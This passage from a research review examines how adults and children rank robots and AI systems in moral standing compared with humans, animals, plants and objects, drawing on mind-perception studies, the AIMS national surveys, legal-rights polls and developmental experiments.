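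A factor analysis sorted the eighteen questions about mental capacities into two groups. Perceived experience covered eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. Perceived agency covered seven, including self-control, memory and planning. Respondents rated Kismet as having moderate agency and almost no experience.

"Almost no experience" is relative here. Respondents compared the characters only with each other, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so a score near 0 means that a character ranked near the bottom of the thirteen. The list had no rock or toaster, so the result can't show whether people thought Kismet feels slightly more than an object does. The robot's description may also have raised its agency score. According to *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), respondents read that Kismet picks up social signals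 and sends back "his own" through gaze, facial expression and babbling. Communication and emotion recognition are two of the seven agency capacities.

Respondents also answered two questions that concerned moral standing more directly. Their answers about which character they would find more painful to harm correlated much more strongly with perceived experience (.85) than with perceived agency (.26). Their answers about which character would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death correlated much more strongly with agency (.82) than with experience (.22). Gray and colleagues concluded that people link experience to moral patiency, and agency to moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong and be held responsible.

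By that rule, people should see a robot like Kismet as a poor candidate for protection but a somewhat better one for blame. However, the article gives correlations rather than Kismet's own position on the two questions, and each correlation is based on only 13 characters. With 13 cases, a correlation of .85 is compatible with a true value from about .56 to .95.

Researchers still use the two dimensions. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) applies them to AI companions but notes that Weisman and colleagues have argued for three (body, heart and mind). The 2007 study is mainly of historical interest as evidence about where machines rank, because it included one robot and no objects, and its sample was self-selected.

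### Fourteen machines and twelve other entities

Ladak and colleagues filled most of these gaps in their 2025 study. They recruited 975 people in the United States through Prolific, in a sample that matched the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Instead of asking about "robots" or "AI" in general, they named 14 systems:

- chatbots: ChatGPT, the companion Replika and the mental health app Wysa
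- other software: the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, the image generator DALL-E, the task-performing program AgentGPT, and two game players, AlphaZero (chess, Go and shogi) and Cicero (the negotiation game Diplomacy)
- machines with bodies: the Roomba vacuum cleaner, the four-legged industrial robot Spot, the robot puppy Jennie, the humanoid Sophia and a Tesla Full Self-Driving car

The other twelve entities were an adult human, a toddler, a chimpanzee, a cat, a chicken, a crab, an ant, a corporation, a river, a hard drive, a rock and a plate. Each participant rated 13 of the 26, so roughly 490 people rated each one. For each entity, participants saw a picture and a description of two or three sentences, then answered two questions each about perceived agency, perceived experience, moral agency and moral patiency.

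To measure moral patiency, the researchers asked participants how wrong it would be to harm the entity and whether it should be treated "with moral concern". Participants answered each from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal"), and the researchers averaged the two answers.

### Above the rock and below the ant

Every machine averaged higher than the rock and lower than the ant on moral patiency. Figures in the table with two decimals are exact averages, and the others are estimates.

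| Entity | Average moral patiency (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Adult human | 95.39 |
| River | above about 53 |
| Corporation | above about 53 |
| Ant | about 47 to 64 |
| Jennie (robot puppy) | 35.92 |
| ChatGPT | between 18 and 36 |
| Roomba | 18.41 |
| Rock | 11.74 |

The estimates come from how Ladak and colleagues classify gaps between entities. They divide each gap by the standard deviation and call it medium if the result is between 0.5 and 0.8, and large if it is 0.8 or more. The 17.5-point gap between Jennie and Roomba counts as medium, so the standard deviation must be between about 22 and 35 points. The ant scored above Jennie by a medium gap, so by about 11 to 28 points. The river and the corporation scored above Jennie by a large gap, so by at least 17.5 points. These estimates assume that answers varied about equally for every entity, which is unlikely to be exactly true, and they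 don't settle the order of the ant, the river and the corporation.

Jennie and Sophia were rated below the ant by a medium margin, and the other twelve machines by a large one. The ant is a low standard of comparison among animals, and no machine's rating came close to that of the crab, the chicken or the cat.

The rock and the ant were at least 35 points apart, and the machines were spread out between them. Roomba was only 7 points above the rock and at least 28 below the ant. Jennie was 24 points above the rock, 17 more than Roomba, and may have been about as close to the ant as to the rock.

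Spot and the self-driving car scored below Jennie and Sophia but above all the remaining machines. The three chatbots came next, with no reliable differences between them, and scored higher than Alexa, Siri, AlphaZero, Cicero and Roomba. The researchers point out that the top four all have physical bodies. Roomba has one too but came last, so a body alone isn't enough for people to give a machine much moral concern.

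The lower boundary is less certain than the upper one. Roomba scored roughly three to five standard errors above the rock, so that difference is unlikely to be due to sampling error, but its lead over the hard drive was not statistically significant. The other thirteen machines scored above all three inert objects, some by a small margin.

The rock's average score was 11.74, which means that some people either gave a rock at least a little concern or used the low end of the scale loosely. Roomba's score of 18 should therefore be compared with the rock's score rather than with zero. On that basis, Roomba's score is 8 percent of the way from the rock's to an adult human's, and Jennie's is 29 percent of the way.

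### How the order changes with the question

On the other three questions, the same participants put machines in quite different company.

| Quality | Lowest machine | Highest machine | Lowest of all 26 entities | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived agency | Jennie, 21.85 | Cicero, 39.42 | Rock, 4.01 | 93.72 |
| Perceived experience | Roomba, 4.86 | Jennie, 16.87 | Plate, 3.64 | 96.93 |
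| Moral agency | Roomba, 23.20 | Self-driving car, 54.58 | Plate, 9.33 | 94.28 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba, 18.41 | Jennie, 35.92 | Rock, 11.74 | 95.39 |

Jennie ranked last among the fourteen machines for perceived agency and first for perceived experience. People rated Cicero the best of the fourteen at planning and acting, but considered only Roomba and AlphaZero less responsible for harm.

On moral agency, the self-driving car matched the chimpanzee, ChatGPT the cat, AlphaZero the chicken and Roomba the crab. "Matched" means that the study found no significant difference between the two, though their scores could still differ by a few points. Sophia, Replika and Wysa scored higher than every animal except the chimpanzee. People don't hold animals very responsible for what they do, so matching a chimpanzee means less here than it would on moral patiency. The car still scored 40 points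 below an adult human. Ladak and colleagues suggest that it scored high for a machine because it can seriously injure people, and that the chatbots Replika and Wysa could do their users serious psychological harm.

ChatGPT, Siri and AgentGPT matched the rock on perceived experience, which is how much people think something can feel. This finding is the most likely to mislead if quoted without the question, because people still gave ChatGPT more moral concern than they gave the rock. Cicero matched a human toddler on perceived agency.

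Depending on the question, the same survey therefore supports the claim that people rank an AI system level with a rock, a chimpanzee or a toddler. Only the fourth question is about how much concern an entity deserves, so it is the one to compare with the moral circle tasks.

Participants saw very little agency or experience in the river or the rock, yet they gave the river more moral concern than they gave any machine. Perceived experience does predict moral patiency across the machines, and *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing* finds a similar link across entities in six countries outside the United States, but it can't explain the river's score. The corporation was also rated low on experience, and its moral patiency score was moderate but higher than any machine's.

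### What the ratings add to the ring placements

Participants ranked machines below animals in both kinds of task. Pauketat and Anthis's circle task and the rating study both included a chimpanzee and a chicken, but their methods had little else in common. This agreement makes it less likely that machines rank low because of the ring format or because of what people imagine when they read the word "robot".

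The two tasks also agree, more loosely, about landscapes. The river scored far above the machines, and the average respondent on the MES places reefs and forests well inside the fringes, the ring where researchers found the machines.

Only the rating study compares machines with inert objects. Its finer scale shows a 7-point gap between a Roomba and a rock, which might both have scored zero in a task with four rings.

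The rating study, however, included no plants or human outgroups; its only humans were an unspecified adult and a toddler. It therefore can't confirm the claims from the circle tasks that machines rank below an apple tree and below a murderer. A tree might well have scored near the river, but it might also have scored below the ant. Converting the ratings into rings can't fill the gap, because an average of 36 has no fixed equivalent on a scale from 0 to 3. The study does show that people rank these machines below humans in general.

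Ratings varied among the machines, so the average for "robots" in the circle results could depend on whether respondents pictured a robot puppy or a vacuum cleaner. That average could also shift from year to year as the familiar machines change.

The ratings also apply only to the particular machines tested. Participants judged existing products, many of them unfamiliar, from short descriptions. ChatGPT's description covered text conversation, answering questions and providing information. People might give different ratings to a system they use every day, or to the hypothetical machines with feelings that some public surveys describe.

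### Concern for the machine or for its owner

The moral patiency score is an average of two answers, one of them about whether it would be wrong to harm the entity. Someone who says it would be wrong to harm a Tesla may be thinking of the person who paid for it, and the answer doesn't separate concern for the owner from concern for the car. A robot puppy that keeps a lonely person company raises the same problem, because destroying it would hurt the owner regardless of its price.

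The descriptions may have encouraged such thoughts, since participants read that a hard drive can hold "personal files" and that a river can provide fresh water and support ecosystems. A high score for the river could therefore reflect concern for the people, fish and birds that depend on it. The Roomba and the hard drive are both household electronics that somebody owns, and their scores did not reliably differ, as one would expect if participants were mostly thinking about property.

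Cost alone does not explain how the machines ranked. A car is worth far more than a robot puppy, yet the puppy scored higher. The chatbots scored above Alexa, although users can own a smart speaker but not ChatGPT. After a supplementary analysis, Ladak and colleagues judged that concern for owners, operators or developers was unlikely to explain their findings. They acknowledged that two questions can't fully separate concern for a machine from the financial cost of damaging it, and recommended measuring both directly.

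The second question, about treating the entity with moral concern, seems less open to this reading, and answers to the two questions agreed closely. The reported reliability of .88 implies a correlation of about .79. But if that figure covers all 26 entities, it would be high even if the answers diverged for cars and robots, because people score humans high and plates low on both questions.

Ownership also can't fully explain why people object to robot abuse. Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (2023) points out that it would put damaging a robot on a par with damaging a car or bicycle, and that it can't explain why people feel disturbed when owners abuse their own robots. Onlookers may object because they think the abuse reveals something unpleasant about the abuser, rather than out of concern for the robot.

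*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), a study of reactions to robot abuse, supports that third reading. Participants reported more anger and guilt when the mistreated robot was two-footed or humanoid than when it was spider-like. As the robots became more humanlike, participants' reasoning focused less on property damage and more on condemning the abuser's character.

The kind of mistreatment also varied, at least in *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), which used robots with the same three labels. In its videos, a person tore off the spider's legs one by one, while people laughed at, kicked and pushed the other two robots. If the 2025 study showed the same scenes, the robot that lost its legs provoked less anger than the two that stumbled and fell, which is the opposite of what concern about repair bills would predict. The comparison is still imperfect, because mockery and kicking may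 look crueller than dismantling.

So an answer about harm can reflect concern for the machine or its owner, or about the character of whoever does the harm. The question may also change how people see the machine. Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube!*, describe robots as blurring the line between "property" and "persons", and note that people may humanise a robot more when someone abuses it. Asking participants to imagine harm to Jennie could have a similar but milder effect.

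Researchers could separate these reasons by varying the story. In one version a stranger destroys the machine, in another the owner destroys it in private, and in a third the machine has no owner and breaks down by accident. If the machine were still rated above the rock in all three, concern for the machine itself would be the most likely explanation. The MES has somewhat less of this problem because its inner rings refer to an obligation to ensure the entity's own welfare, and people who only felt sympathy for a car's owner probably wouldn't place the car there.

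If the property objection is right, concern for owners raises the scores of machines but not the ant's, since few people own ants. Without that concern, the machines would score even further below the ant, and the Roomba's seven-point lead over the rock could disappear.

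## Public surveys across countries and years

The placements and ratings of machines described so far come mostly from studies of a few hundred paid volunteers in the United States. National surveys reach more people and a wider range of them, but their questions are blunter. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies digital minds, began the main series, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, in 2021. For each wave, the polling company Ipsos and its partners recruit American adults to match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income.

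| Wave | National sample |
|---|---|
| November–December 2021 | 1,232 |
| April–May 2023 | 1,169 |
| 2023, second survey | 1,099 |
| November–December 2024 | 1,099 (plus 1,510 people from Prolific) |

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the first three samples, 3,500 people in all. The institute ran another wave in 2025, according to *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026), but the results don't seem to be public yet.

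### Sentient AI beside animals and the environment

AIMS respondents say how far they agree with each statement, or choose "No opinion", rather than sorting entities into rings. Two of the statements have separate versions for AI, animals and the environment. One is that the entity deserves "to be included in the moral circle", and the other is that its welfare is among the most important social issues in the world today.

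In 2021, Americans gave more moral consideration to animals and the environment than to sentient AI, as Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) repeated the comparison after the release of ChatGPT, in an update with the same title, and again found clear differences between all three.

The moral circle statement refers to "sentient" robots and AIs, which the researchers defined as those capable of positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. In the circle tasks, respondents could put a robot on the fringes simply because they thought it felt nothing. AIMS respondents ranked robots and AIs below animals even though the statement described them as sentient. Some respondents who think machines can never suffer may have rejected that premise and answered about the machines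 they know.

The gap between sentient AI and the other two, animals and the environment, is wide. In 2021, whether a question was about AI, animals or the environment explained 24 percent of the total variation in answers about the moral circle. If animals and the environment scored about the same, and answers about all three varied equally, that share puts sentient AI about 1.2 standard deviations below the other two. In their rating study, Ladak and colleagues called any gap above 0.8 large. For the statement about welfare as a social issue, the share was 34 percent and the implied gap was about 1.5 standard deviations.

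Respondents also answered the questions about AI before the questions about animals and the environment. As in the rating study, machines ranked low without a picture of nested circles to prompt comparisons.

The level of agreement depends heavily on the statement. These are some of the 2021 figures that Pauketat and colleagues give:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve protection from people who enjoy inflicting pain on them | 82% |
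| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% |
| Physically damaging sentient AIs without their consent is wrong | 68% |
| Sentient AIs deserve a place in the moral circle | 48% |
| Sentient AIs should have legal rights | 37% |
| The welfare of AIs is one of the most important social issues today | 30% |

Different rows could support opposite conclusions about whether Americans embrace or reject sentient machines. Eighty percent also agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans, which means many respondents must have endorsed both respect for AIs and their subservience. The percentages don't show where people rank AIs relative to other entities, because people might agree just as readily that a murderer shouldn't be tortured.

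The 48 percent figure leaves out people who chose "No opinion". On the statements about how to treat sentient AI, an average of 17 percent chose that option, compared with 4 or 5 percent on the statements about animals and the environment. If the moral circle statement drew a typical share of "No opinion" responses, only about 40 percent of the whole sample agreed with it. The researchers did not define "moral circle", so someone who agreed may have meant anything from full moral standing to minimal concern.

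### Eleven kinds of AI

AIMS respondents also rate how much moral concern they think they should show for 11 kinds of AI, with higher numbers meaning more concern. In 2021, exact digital copies of human brains averaged 3.33 and AI video game characters averaged 2.46. Ladak and colleagues summarise the order as digital human brains and human-like robots first, then digital animal brains and animal-like robots, and video game characters last.

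The order is fairly clear. In 2023, 50 of the 55 possible pairs differed significantly. Several kinds in the middle are tied, though. For example, people showed about the same concern for animal-like companion robots, human-like retail robots and digital copies of animals.

With more than a thousand respondents, even small differences are statistically significant. The kind of AI explained only about 5 percent of the variation in concern in both 2021 and 2023. Most of the variation came from differences between respondents and from their individual reactions to particular machines. A person who shows little concern for a factory robot is also likely to show little for a virtual avatar.

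The order resembles that in the 2025 rating study, where a robot puppy and the humanoid Sophia ranked highest among 14 real systems. In both studies, people showed more concern for machines that look like living things or copy them. The 11 AIMS ratings include no animals, plants or objects, so the 3.33 for digital brains doesn't show whether people would rank them above an animal such as a chicken.

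### Legal protection and rights

Some surveys have asked what legal rights machines should have instead of how much people care about them. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), Lima and colleagues asked 1,270 people online about 11 rights that future robots and AI might have. According to Ladak and colleagues, most people weakly supported protection from cruelty and didn't support any of the other ten. Opinions became more favourable after people read about nonhuman entities that already hold legal rights, which suggests that many respondents hadn't thought much about the question. The results can't show where robots and AI rank relative to other entities because they don't include ratings of those entities.

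In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter asked 1,061 American adults about sentient AI and eight other groups: people in the country's jurisdiction, people outside it, people in the near future, people in the far future, animals, the environment, corporations and unions. About a third would grant sentient AI legal personhood, or standing to bring a lawsuit, in at least some cases, a smaller share than for any other group. When respondents rated how much the law should protect each group, sentient AI came second to last, above corporations.

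This list lets us compare sentient AI with two kinds of distant people, foreigners and those not yet born, and sentient AI ranked below both. But legal protection isn't the same as moral concern. A respondent might care about a machine's suffering and still think courts would be a poor way to prevent it, or favour corporate personhood because it lets customers sue a company.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) put similar questions to 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The researchers had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. The survey defined subjective experience as the ability to perceive and feel things from one's own point of view. Support for protecting AI systems with this ability was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses.

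Respondents also said what an AI system should have or do if they were confident that it had subjective experience. Each item went to a subset of about 340 members of the public and 230 researchers.

| An AI system with subjective experience should | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all other beings well | 85% | 81% |
| Answer for its actions | 77% | 74% |
| Receive care and protection, as pets do | 55% | 48% |
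| Have "computing rights", such as access to energy | 49% | 35% |
| Receive the same respect and treatment as other people | 49% | 43% |
| Have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 57% |
| Have some civil and political rights | 36% | 29% |
| Have the autonomy to act freely | 33% | 29% |

About half the public agreed that such a system should receive the same respect and treatment as people, but it ranked far below animals in the direct comparison. People are evidently more willing to agree with generous statements about machines than to rank machines above anything else. The table also shows the same pattern as the rating study, where most machines scored higher on how responsible they are for harm than on how wrong it is to harm them.

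These answers concern hypothetical machines. The median member of the public gave a 5 percent chance that AI systems had subjective experience in 2024, but wanted to be 67 percent confident that a system had it before giving that system any moral consideration. By that standard, most people would give current systems none. But they don't seem to apply the standard strictly, since the AIMS respondents expressed some concern even for video game characters.

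Across these surveys, corporations rank closest to machines, though which of the two comes last varies. Martínez and Winter's respondents wanted slightly less legal protection for corporations than for sentient AI, while Ladak and colleagues' respondents gave a corporation more moral concern than any of 14 real machines. Neither AIMS nor Martínez and Winter's survey included murderers, so the claim that people rank machines below villains still depends on the 283 respondents in Pauketat and Anthis's circle task.

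### National samples and paid volunteers

Researchers have partly tested, within the United States, whether the low rank depends on who answers. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares answers to the AIMS questions collected in late 2024 from the usual Ipsos sample and from 1,510 people recruited through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option. The two samples differed significantly on 82 percent of the questions.

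| Average score | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Moral concern for the 11 kinds of AI | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Mind perceived in current AI (0 to 100) | 45.61 | 40.62 |
| Concern for how people treat sentient AI (1 to 7) | 3.98 | 3.79 |
| Caution about developing sentient AI (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 4.51 |
| Perceived threat from AI (1 to 7) | 4.72 | 4.47 |

The Prolific sample showed less moral concern, by a gap of 0.43, or about 0.45 of a standard deviation, which is half as large as the 2021 gap between digital human brains and video game characters. This is surprising because the Prolific sample was more liberal and had more experience of AI, and people with more exposure to AI tend to show more moral concern for it. Differences in age, politics, income, exposure to AI and the other characteristics in the researchers' model explained only 4 percent of the gap, so reweighting a Prolific sample to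 match the population wouldn't remove it.

Several of the results in earlier sections come from people recruited through Prolific, including Pauketat and Anthis's circle task, Ladak and colleagues' rating study, and Dreksler and colleagues' public sample. The circle-task respondents were young, which probably made those results too favourable to machines, but using Prolific may have made them too unfavourable. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

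In a circle task, a shift of 0.45 of a standard deviation would move a machine inward by about 0.4 of a ring if placements of the machine varied about as much as placements of the apple tree did on the MESx. That is slightly more than the distance between the murderer and the apple tree, but it would change the machine's rank only if the national sample placed the murderer and the tree about where the Prolific sample did.

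The Ipsos respondents scored higher on everything in the table, including threat, caution and concern. They may see AI as both more dangerous and more deserving of care, or they may be more inclined to agree with statements and choose high numbers whatever the subject. In the second case, they would score trees and murderers higher too, and the order would stay much the same.

The most consistent finding is that robots and AI rank below animals. It appears in the Ipsos samples of 2021 and 2023 and in two Prolific samples, with different questions each time. Researchers have not yet given a national sample a task that includes villains, plants and machines, so the order of these lowest-ranked groups is untested outside Prolific.

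### Before and after ChatGPT

The first two AIMS waves are the best available test of whether chatbots changed the moral standing people give machines, because ChatGPT appeared between them. Respondents in 2023 saw AI as more threatening than those in 2021 did and attributed more mind to current systems, particularly the ability to think analytically. Opinion otherwise changed little. Of the 93 comparisons Pauketat and colleagues made between the two waves, nine were statistically significant. Only one of those nine measured moral concern for a particular kind of AI, and it showed an increase for animal-like companion robots.

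Anthis and colleagues, by contrast, report that moral concern rose over the same period for 10 of the 11 kinds of AI. Part of the disagreement may come from the 2023 report's correction for multiple comparisons, which reduces false alarms but can also hide small real changes. The raw averages in the 2023 report rose for other kinds of AI too, including complex language algorithms, the category closest to ChatGPT.

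Other answers moved slightly the opposite way. Fewer people agreed in 2023 that sentient AIs deserve respect or a place in the moral circle, though these declines were small enough to be due to chance. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that alarm about AI may compete with concern for it. Support for a global ban on developing sentient AI also grew, from 58 percent in 2021 to 62 percent in 2023 and 66 percent in 2024, but this is weak evidence that AI's moral standing fell. In the 2021 data, this kind of caution was unrelated to moral consideration, and a person might support a ban to prevent machines from suffering.

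A rise in concern for AI also wouldn't by itself change its rank, which depends on the gap between AI and other entities. That gap hardly changed between 2021 and 2023. Which entity people were asked about explained 24 percent of the variation in answers about the moral circle in 2021 and 25 percent in 2023, which implies a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations in both years. For the statement about welfare, the share fell from 34 to 29 percent, which implies that the gap narrowed from about 1.5 to 1.4 standard deviations.

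The interval was short, however, and respondents in the 2023 wave answered five or six months after ChatGPT's release. At the end of 2024, only 29 percent of the national sample said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI, and 48 percent reported none of the experiences with AI on the researchers' list. In the Prolific sample, 64 percent had had such a conversation. The surveys so far were therefore conducted when most of the public had not yet had a conversation with a machine, or at least didn't think of it as one.

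Dreksler and colleagues' survey still found AI far below animals and the environment in May 2024, but it used different questions from earlier surveys, so it can't show whether the gap had narrowed. A stable rank in 2025 and 2026 is an assumption, which the unpublished 2025 wave could test if the researchers again asked about animals and the environment. Nobody has repeated a moral circle task that includes machines, so there is no evidence on whether their rank relative to apple trees and murderers has changed.

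### Other countries and animism

Much less is known about other countries. Anthis and colleagues hesitate to extend their findings beyond the United States, and no national survey elsewhere seems to have repeated the AIMS comparison of AI with animals and the environment. Kirkland and colleagues found only small differences between countries in total moral expansiveness, which is some reason to expect similar rankings elsewhere, but their list contained no machines.

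Dreksler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, including some outside the United States, in countries such as China and Israel. The respondents don't represent the public of any country, because they work on AI and only 6 percent of those who received the invitation took part.

Large, representative surveys of adults in the European Union, cited in Pauketat and colleagues' 2026 paper on mental models, found growing caution between 2012 and 2017 about robots in health care, elder care and driving. These surveys covered acceptance of robots, which is a poor measure of their moral standing. Someone may refuse to let a robot look after a parent and still think it wrong to torture one, or welcome the robot as a useful appliance but think it deserves no moral concern.

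The same problem affects the common claim that Shinto and Buddhist traditions, in which objects and natural places can have spirits, lead Japanese people to grant robots a higher standing than Westerners do. The best-known comparative data are about attitudes, and they don't fit the claim well. *The Influence of People's Culture and Prior Experiences with Aibo on Their Attitude Towards Robots* (Bartneck et al., 2007) reports the results of a questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots, completed by 467 people from seven countries. The Japanese respondents were less positive than the researchers had expected, and the Americans were the most positive. About half the participants came from online communities of enthusiasts for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the averages may not represent any country well.

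The 2021 AIMS data give the claim some support, since Americans who believed more strongly that artificial beings can have spirits tended to show more moral consideration for AI. But a link between individuals in one country doesn't establish a difference between countries. Japanese people might hold such beliefs more often and still differ from Americans in other ways that lower the standing of robots. Many people who take part in Shinto rituals may also not believe that machines have spirits.

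Even if animism does raise concern for robots, it may not raise their rank relative to plants, because a tradition that finds spirits in machines usually finds them in trees, rivers and mountains as well. As an invented example, suppose that Americans place a robot at 0.6, a murderer at 0.7 and an apple tree at 1.1 on the MES, and that animist beliefs add 0.5 to the robot and the tree. The robot would move to 1.1, well inside the fringes, but the tree would move to 1.6 and stay just as far ahead. Beliefs about the spirits of objects would not raise the murderer's score, so the robot would overtake him.

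To test this, researchers would need to give people in Japan and the United States the same list, including robots, trees, rivers, foreigners and murderers, and ask about their animist beliefs. Comparing ranks within each country would also reduce the problem that people in different countries use rating scales differently. No such study seems to exist for Japan or anywhere else in Asia. The Sentience Institute has a current project on interactions with robots in Japan, but it studies spillover effects, not where robots rank.

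## Studies of children

Every ranking so far comes from adults. If young children ranked machines in the same way, the adult order would probably depend little on what people learn about machines as they grow up. But one team gave children a circle task that included no machines, and several others asked children about robots without using circles.

### Children's circles

*The developmental origins of moral concern* tested 151 children aged 4 to 10 at a science museum. The children placed up to 24 pictures, one at a time, on a mat with three rings. The inner ring was for entities they really cared about, the middle ring for those they cared about a little, and the outer ring for those they didn't care about at all. The outer ring therefore corresponds to "outside the moral boundary" on the MES, not to the fringes.

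The pictures came from twelve categories, including family and friends, outgroups, villains, pets, food animals, plants and objects. The objects were inert, such as plates and shoes, and no picture showed a robot or any other artificial entity.

Children already showed much of the order found in adults. At all ages, they cared more about family than about other members of their ingroup, more about the ingroup than about outgroups, and more about animals such as dolphins than about animals such as beetles. But younger children only slightly favoured humans over other forms of life. Excluding villains, the odds of being placed nearer the centre were about 1.2 times as high for humans as for other forms of life among younger children, and about 1.8 times as high among older ones. The University of Queensland's *Caring for the sick and casting out villains* (2018), a news release about the study,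 reports that four-year-olds ranked a chicken above a sick person.

Older children cared more than younger ones about sick children, people in wheelchairs and trees, and less about cats and plates. Concern for the other 19 entities did not change reliably with age. If children think of robots as objects, their concern for robots should fall further below their concern for trees as they grow up.

The average level of concern was about the same at every age, but younger children were more likely to say either that they cared a lot about something or that they didn't care at all. Older children used the middle ring more and excluded fewer entities completely.

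The most important result for machines is that children of all ages placed objects nearer the centre than villains such as bullies. The odds of a place nearer the centre were about seven times as high for an object as for a villain. A robot ranked only as high as a shoe would therefore still outrank a bully, so it is doubtful that children would put machines below villains, as the adults in Pauketat and Anthis's circle task apparently did. However, a bully is much milder than a murderer, and children may care about shoes simply because they are useful or familiar.

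The researchers accept that younger children may have sorted the pictures partly by familiarity or liking. Neldner, Wilks and colleagues later found, in *I May Not Like You, but I Still Care* (2023), that children distinguish moral concern from related ideas. In the first study, children who cared more about the human entities also gave slightly more stickers to children they didn't know (a correlation of .17 after allowing for age). Concern for the nonhuman entities was almost uncorrelated with giving (.02), but the stickers went to other children, so this is weak evidence of whether concern for a tree or a cat was moral.

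### Robots between animals and objects

Sommer, Nielsen and colleagues (2019), in *Children’s perceptions of the moral worth of live agents*, asked children aged 4 to 10 to judge acts towards living things (including a child and a dog), robots and inanimate objects. The acts included physically harming an entity, giving it away and placing a box over it. Robots fell between the living and the non-living things, according to the summary by Ayalon and colleagues (2023) in *When it is ok to give the Robot Less*.

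Children place robots roughly where American adults placed named AI systems in Ladak and colleagues' ratings, above a rock and below an ant. Children differ more clearly from adults in how they rank humans and animals. In Sommer and colleagues' study, children thought hurting a dog was as wrong as hurting a child, but giving away a child was worse than giving away a dog.

Judgments of animal-like robots and objects changed with age, but judgments of humanoid robots did not. This complicates any simple account in which children gradually stop caring about robots, since later researchers studied humanoid robots most.

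Children can rank a robot that looks like an animal close to a real animal. In an experiment by Melson and colleagues (2009), described in The Psychologist, children met a robot dog and a living one. They were no more willing to say that hitting the robot dog was okay than that hitting the real dog was. Older children tended to see the robot as less real. The most consistent finding among adults, that machines rank below animals, therefore has some support among children but doesn't hold for every machine and every question.

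Across two experiments with 273 children aged 4 to 9, *When it is ok to give the Robot Less* found that children considered an unequal split fairer when a robot received the smaller share than when another child did.

### A boy, a robot and a toy bear

*Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2025) gives the fullest comparison of children and adults. In its first experiment, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard two short stories about a character named Drew. In one, a boy named Matt pushed Drew to the ground, and in the other he called Drew a mean name. Drew was a boy for some children, a humanoid robot for others, and a toy bear for the rest.

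After each story, the children said whether it hurt Drew and, if so, whether by "a teeny bit, a little bit, or a lot". The researchers scored the answers from 0 (no) to 3 (a lot). They asked in the same way whether Drew could feel anger, fear, hunger and happiness (perceived experience), and whether he had self-control, memory, communication and planning (perceived agency). In the second experiment, 156 American adults from Mechanical Turk received the same stories and questions.

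| Average score (0 to 3) | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Children** | | | |
| How much it hurt Drew | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Perceived experience | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Perceived agency | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| **Adults** | | | |
| How much it hurt Drew | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Perceived experience | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Perceived agency | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |

Adults thought that the robot was hurt no more than the toy bear. Children put it halfway between the bear and the boy.

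The harm scores only weakly support Reinecke and colleagues' conclusion that children saw the robot and the boy as suffering to a similar degree, and more than the bear. The robot's score was 0.38 below the boy's, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = .06). It was 0.36 above the bear's, which is probably not significant either, by a rough estimate from the published spreads. A claim that children saw the robot as similar to the bear would have about as much support. When the researchers counted only whether children said yes or no, answers about harm didn't differ between the three characters.

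The children distinguished the robot from the bear more clearly when asked about punishment. They thought Matt deserved about as much punishment for mistreating the robot (2.43) as for mistreating the boy (2.58), and much less for mistreating the bear (1.56). Here too, the differences disappeared when the researchers counted only yes and no answers, so the differences were in how much punishment the children thought he deserved, not whether he deserved any.

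Children also scored the bear higher than adults did, by 1.18 points, compared with 1.64 points for the robot. Much of the gap over the robot may therefore come from children's general readiness to say that things can be hurt. The extra 0.46 points for the robot is a little under two standard errors, so it's only suggestive.

Adults wanted less punishment for mistreating the robot than for mistreating the boy, but 0.56 points more than for mistreating the bear, a difference of about three standard errors. So they didn't treat the robot as a toy on every question. Their harm ratings may reflect what they think a robot can feel more than how much concern they think it deserves.

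"Hurt" is also ambiguous. Adults gave the bear 0.86 for harm but only 0.29 for experience, so some may have taken it to mean "damaged". The researchers accepted that people can believe an entity suffers without caring morally that it does, and they replaced the question in their next experiment.

### How judgments change between five and ten

In the third experiment, 148 children aged 5 to 10 heard about the boy, the robot and the bear, and said in each case whether Matt's behaviour was "okay" or "not okay". Because each child judged all three characters, this experiment gives a truer ranking than the first. The boy came first, the robot second and the bear third. The gap between the boy and the robot was about a quarter of the gap between the boy and the bear.

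The older the children were, the more acceptable they found mistreating the robot or the bear, relative to mistreating the boy. The two trends were about equally steep (coefficients of −0.10 and −0.13, with widely overlapping margins of error), so these figures don't show that children judged the robot more like the bear as they got older. Between five and ten, children seem to set humans further apart from everything else. If the adult tendency to rate a robot and a toy as equally hurt develops with age at all, it must develop later.

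Children's beliefs about the robot's mind changed more with age. Older children credited it with less agency relative to the boy than younger children did, and with much less experience. The older the children were, the more likely they were to say that it couldn't feel hunger or fear.

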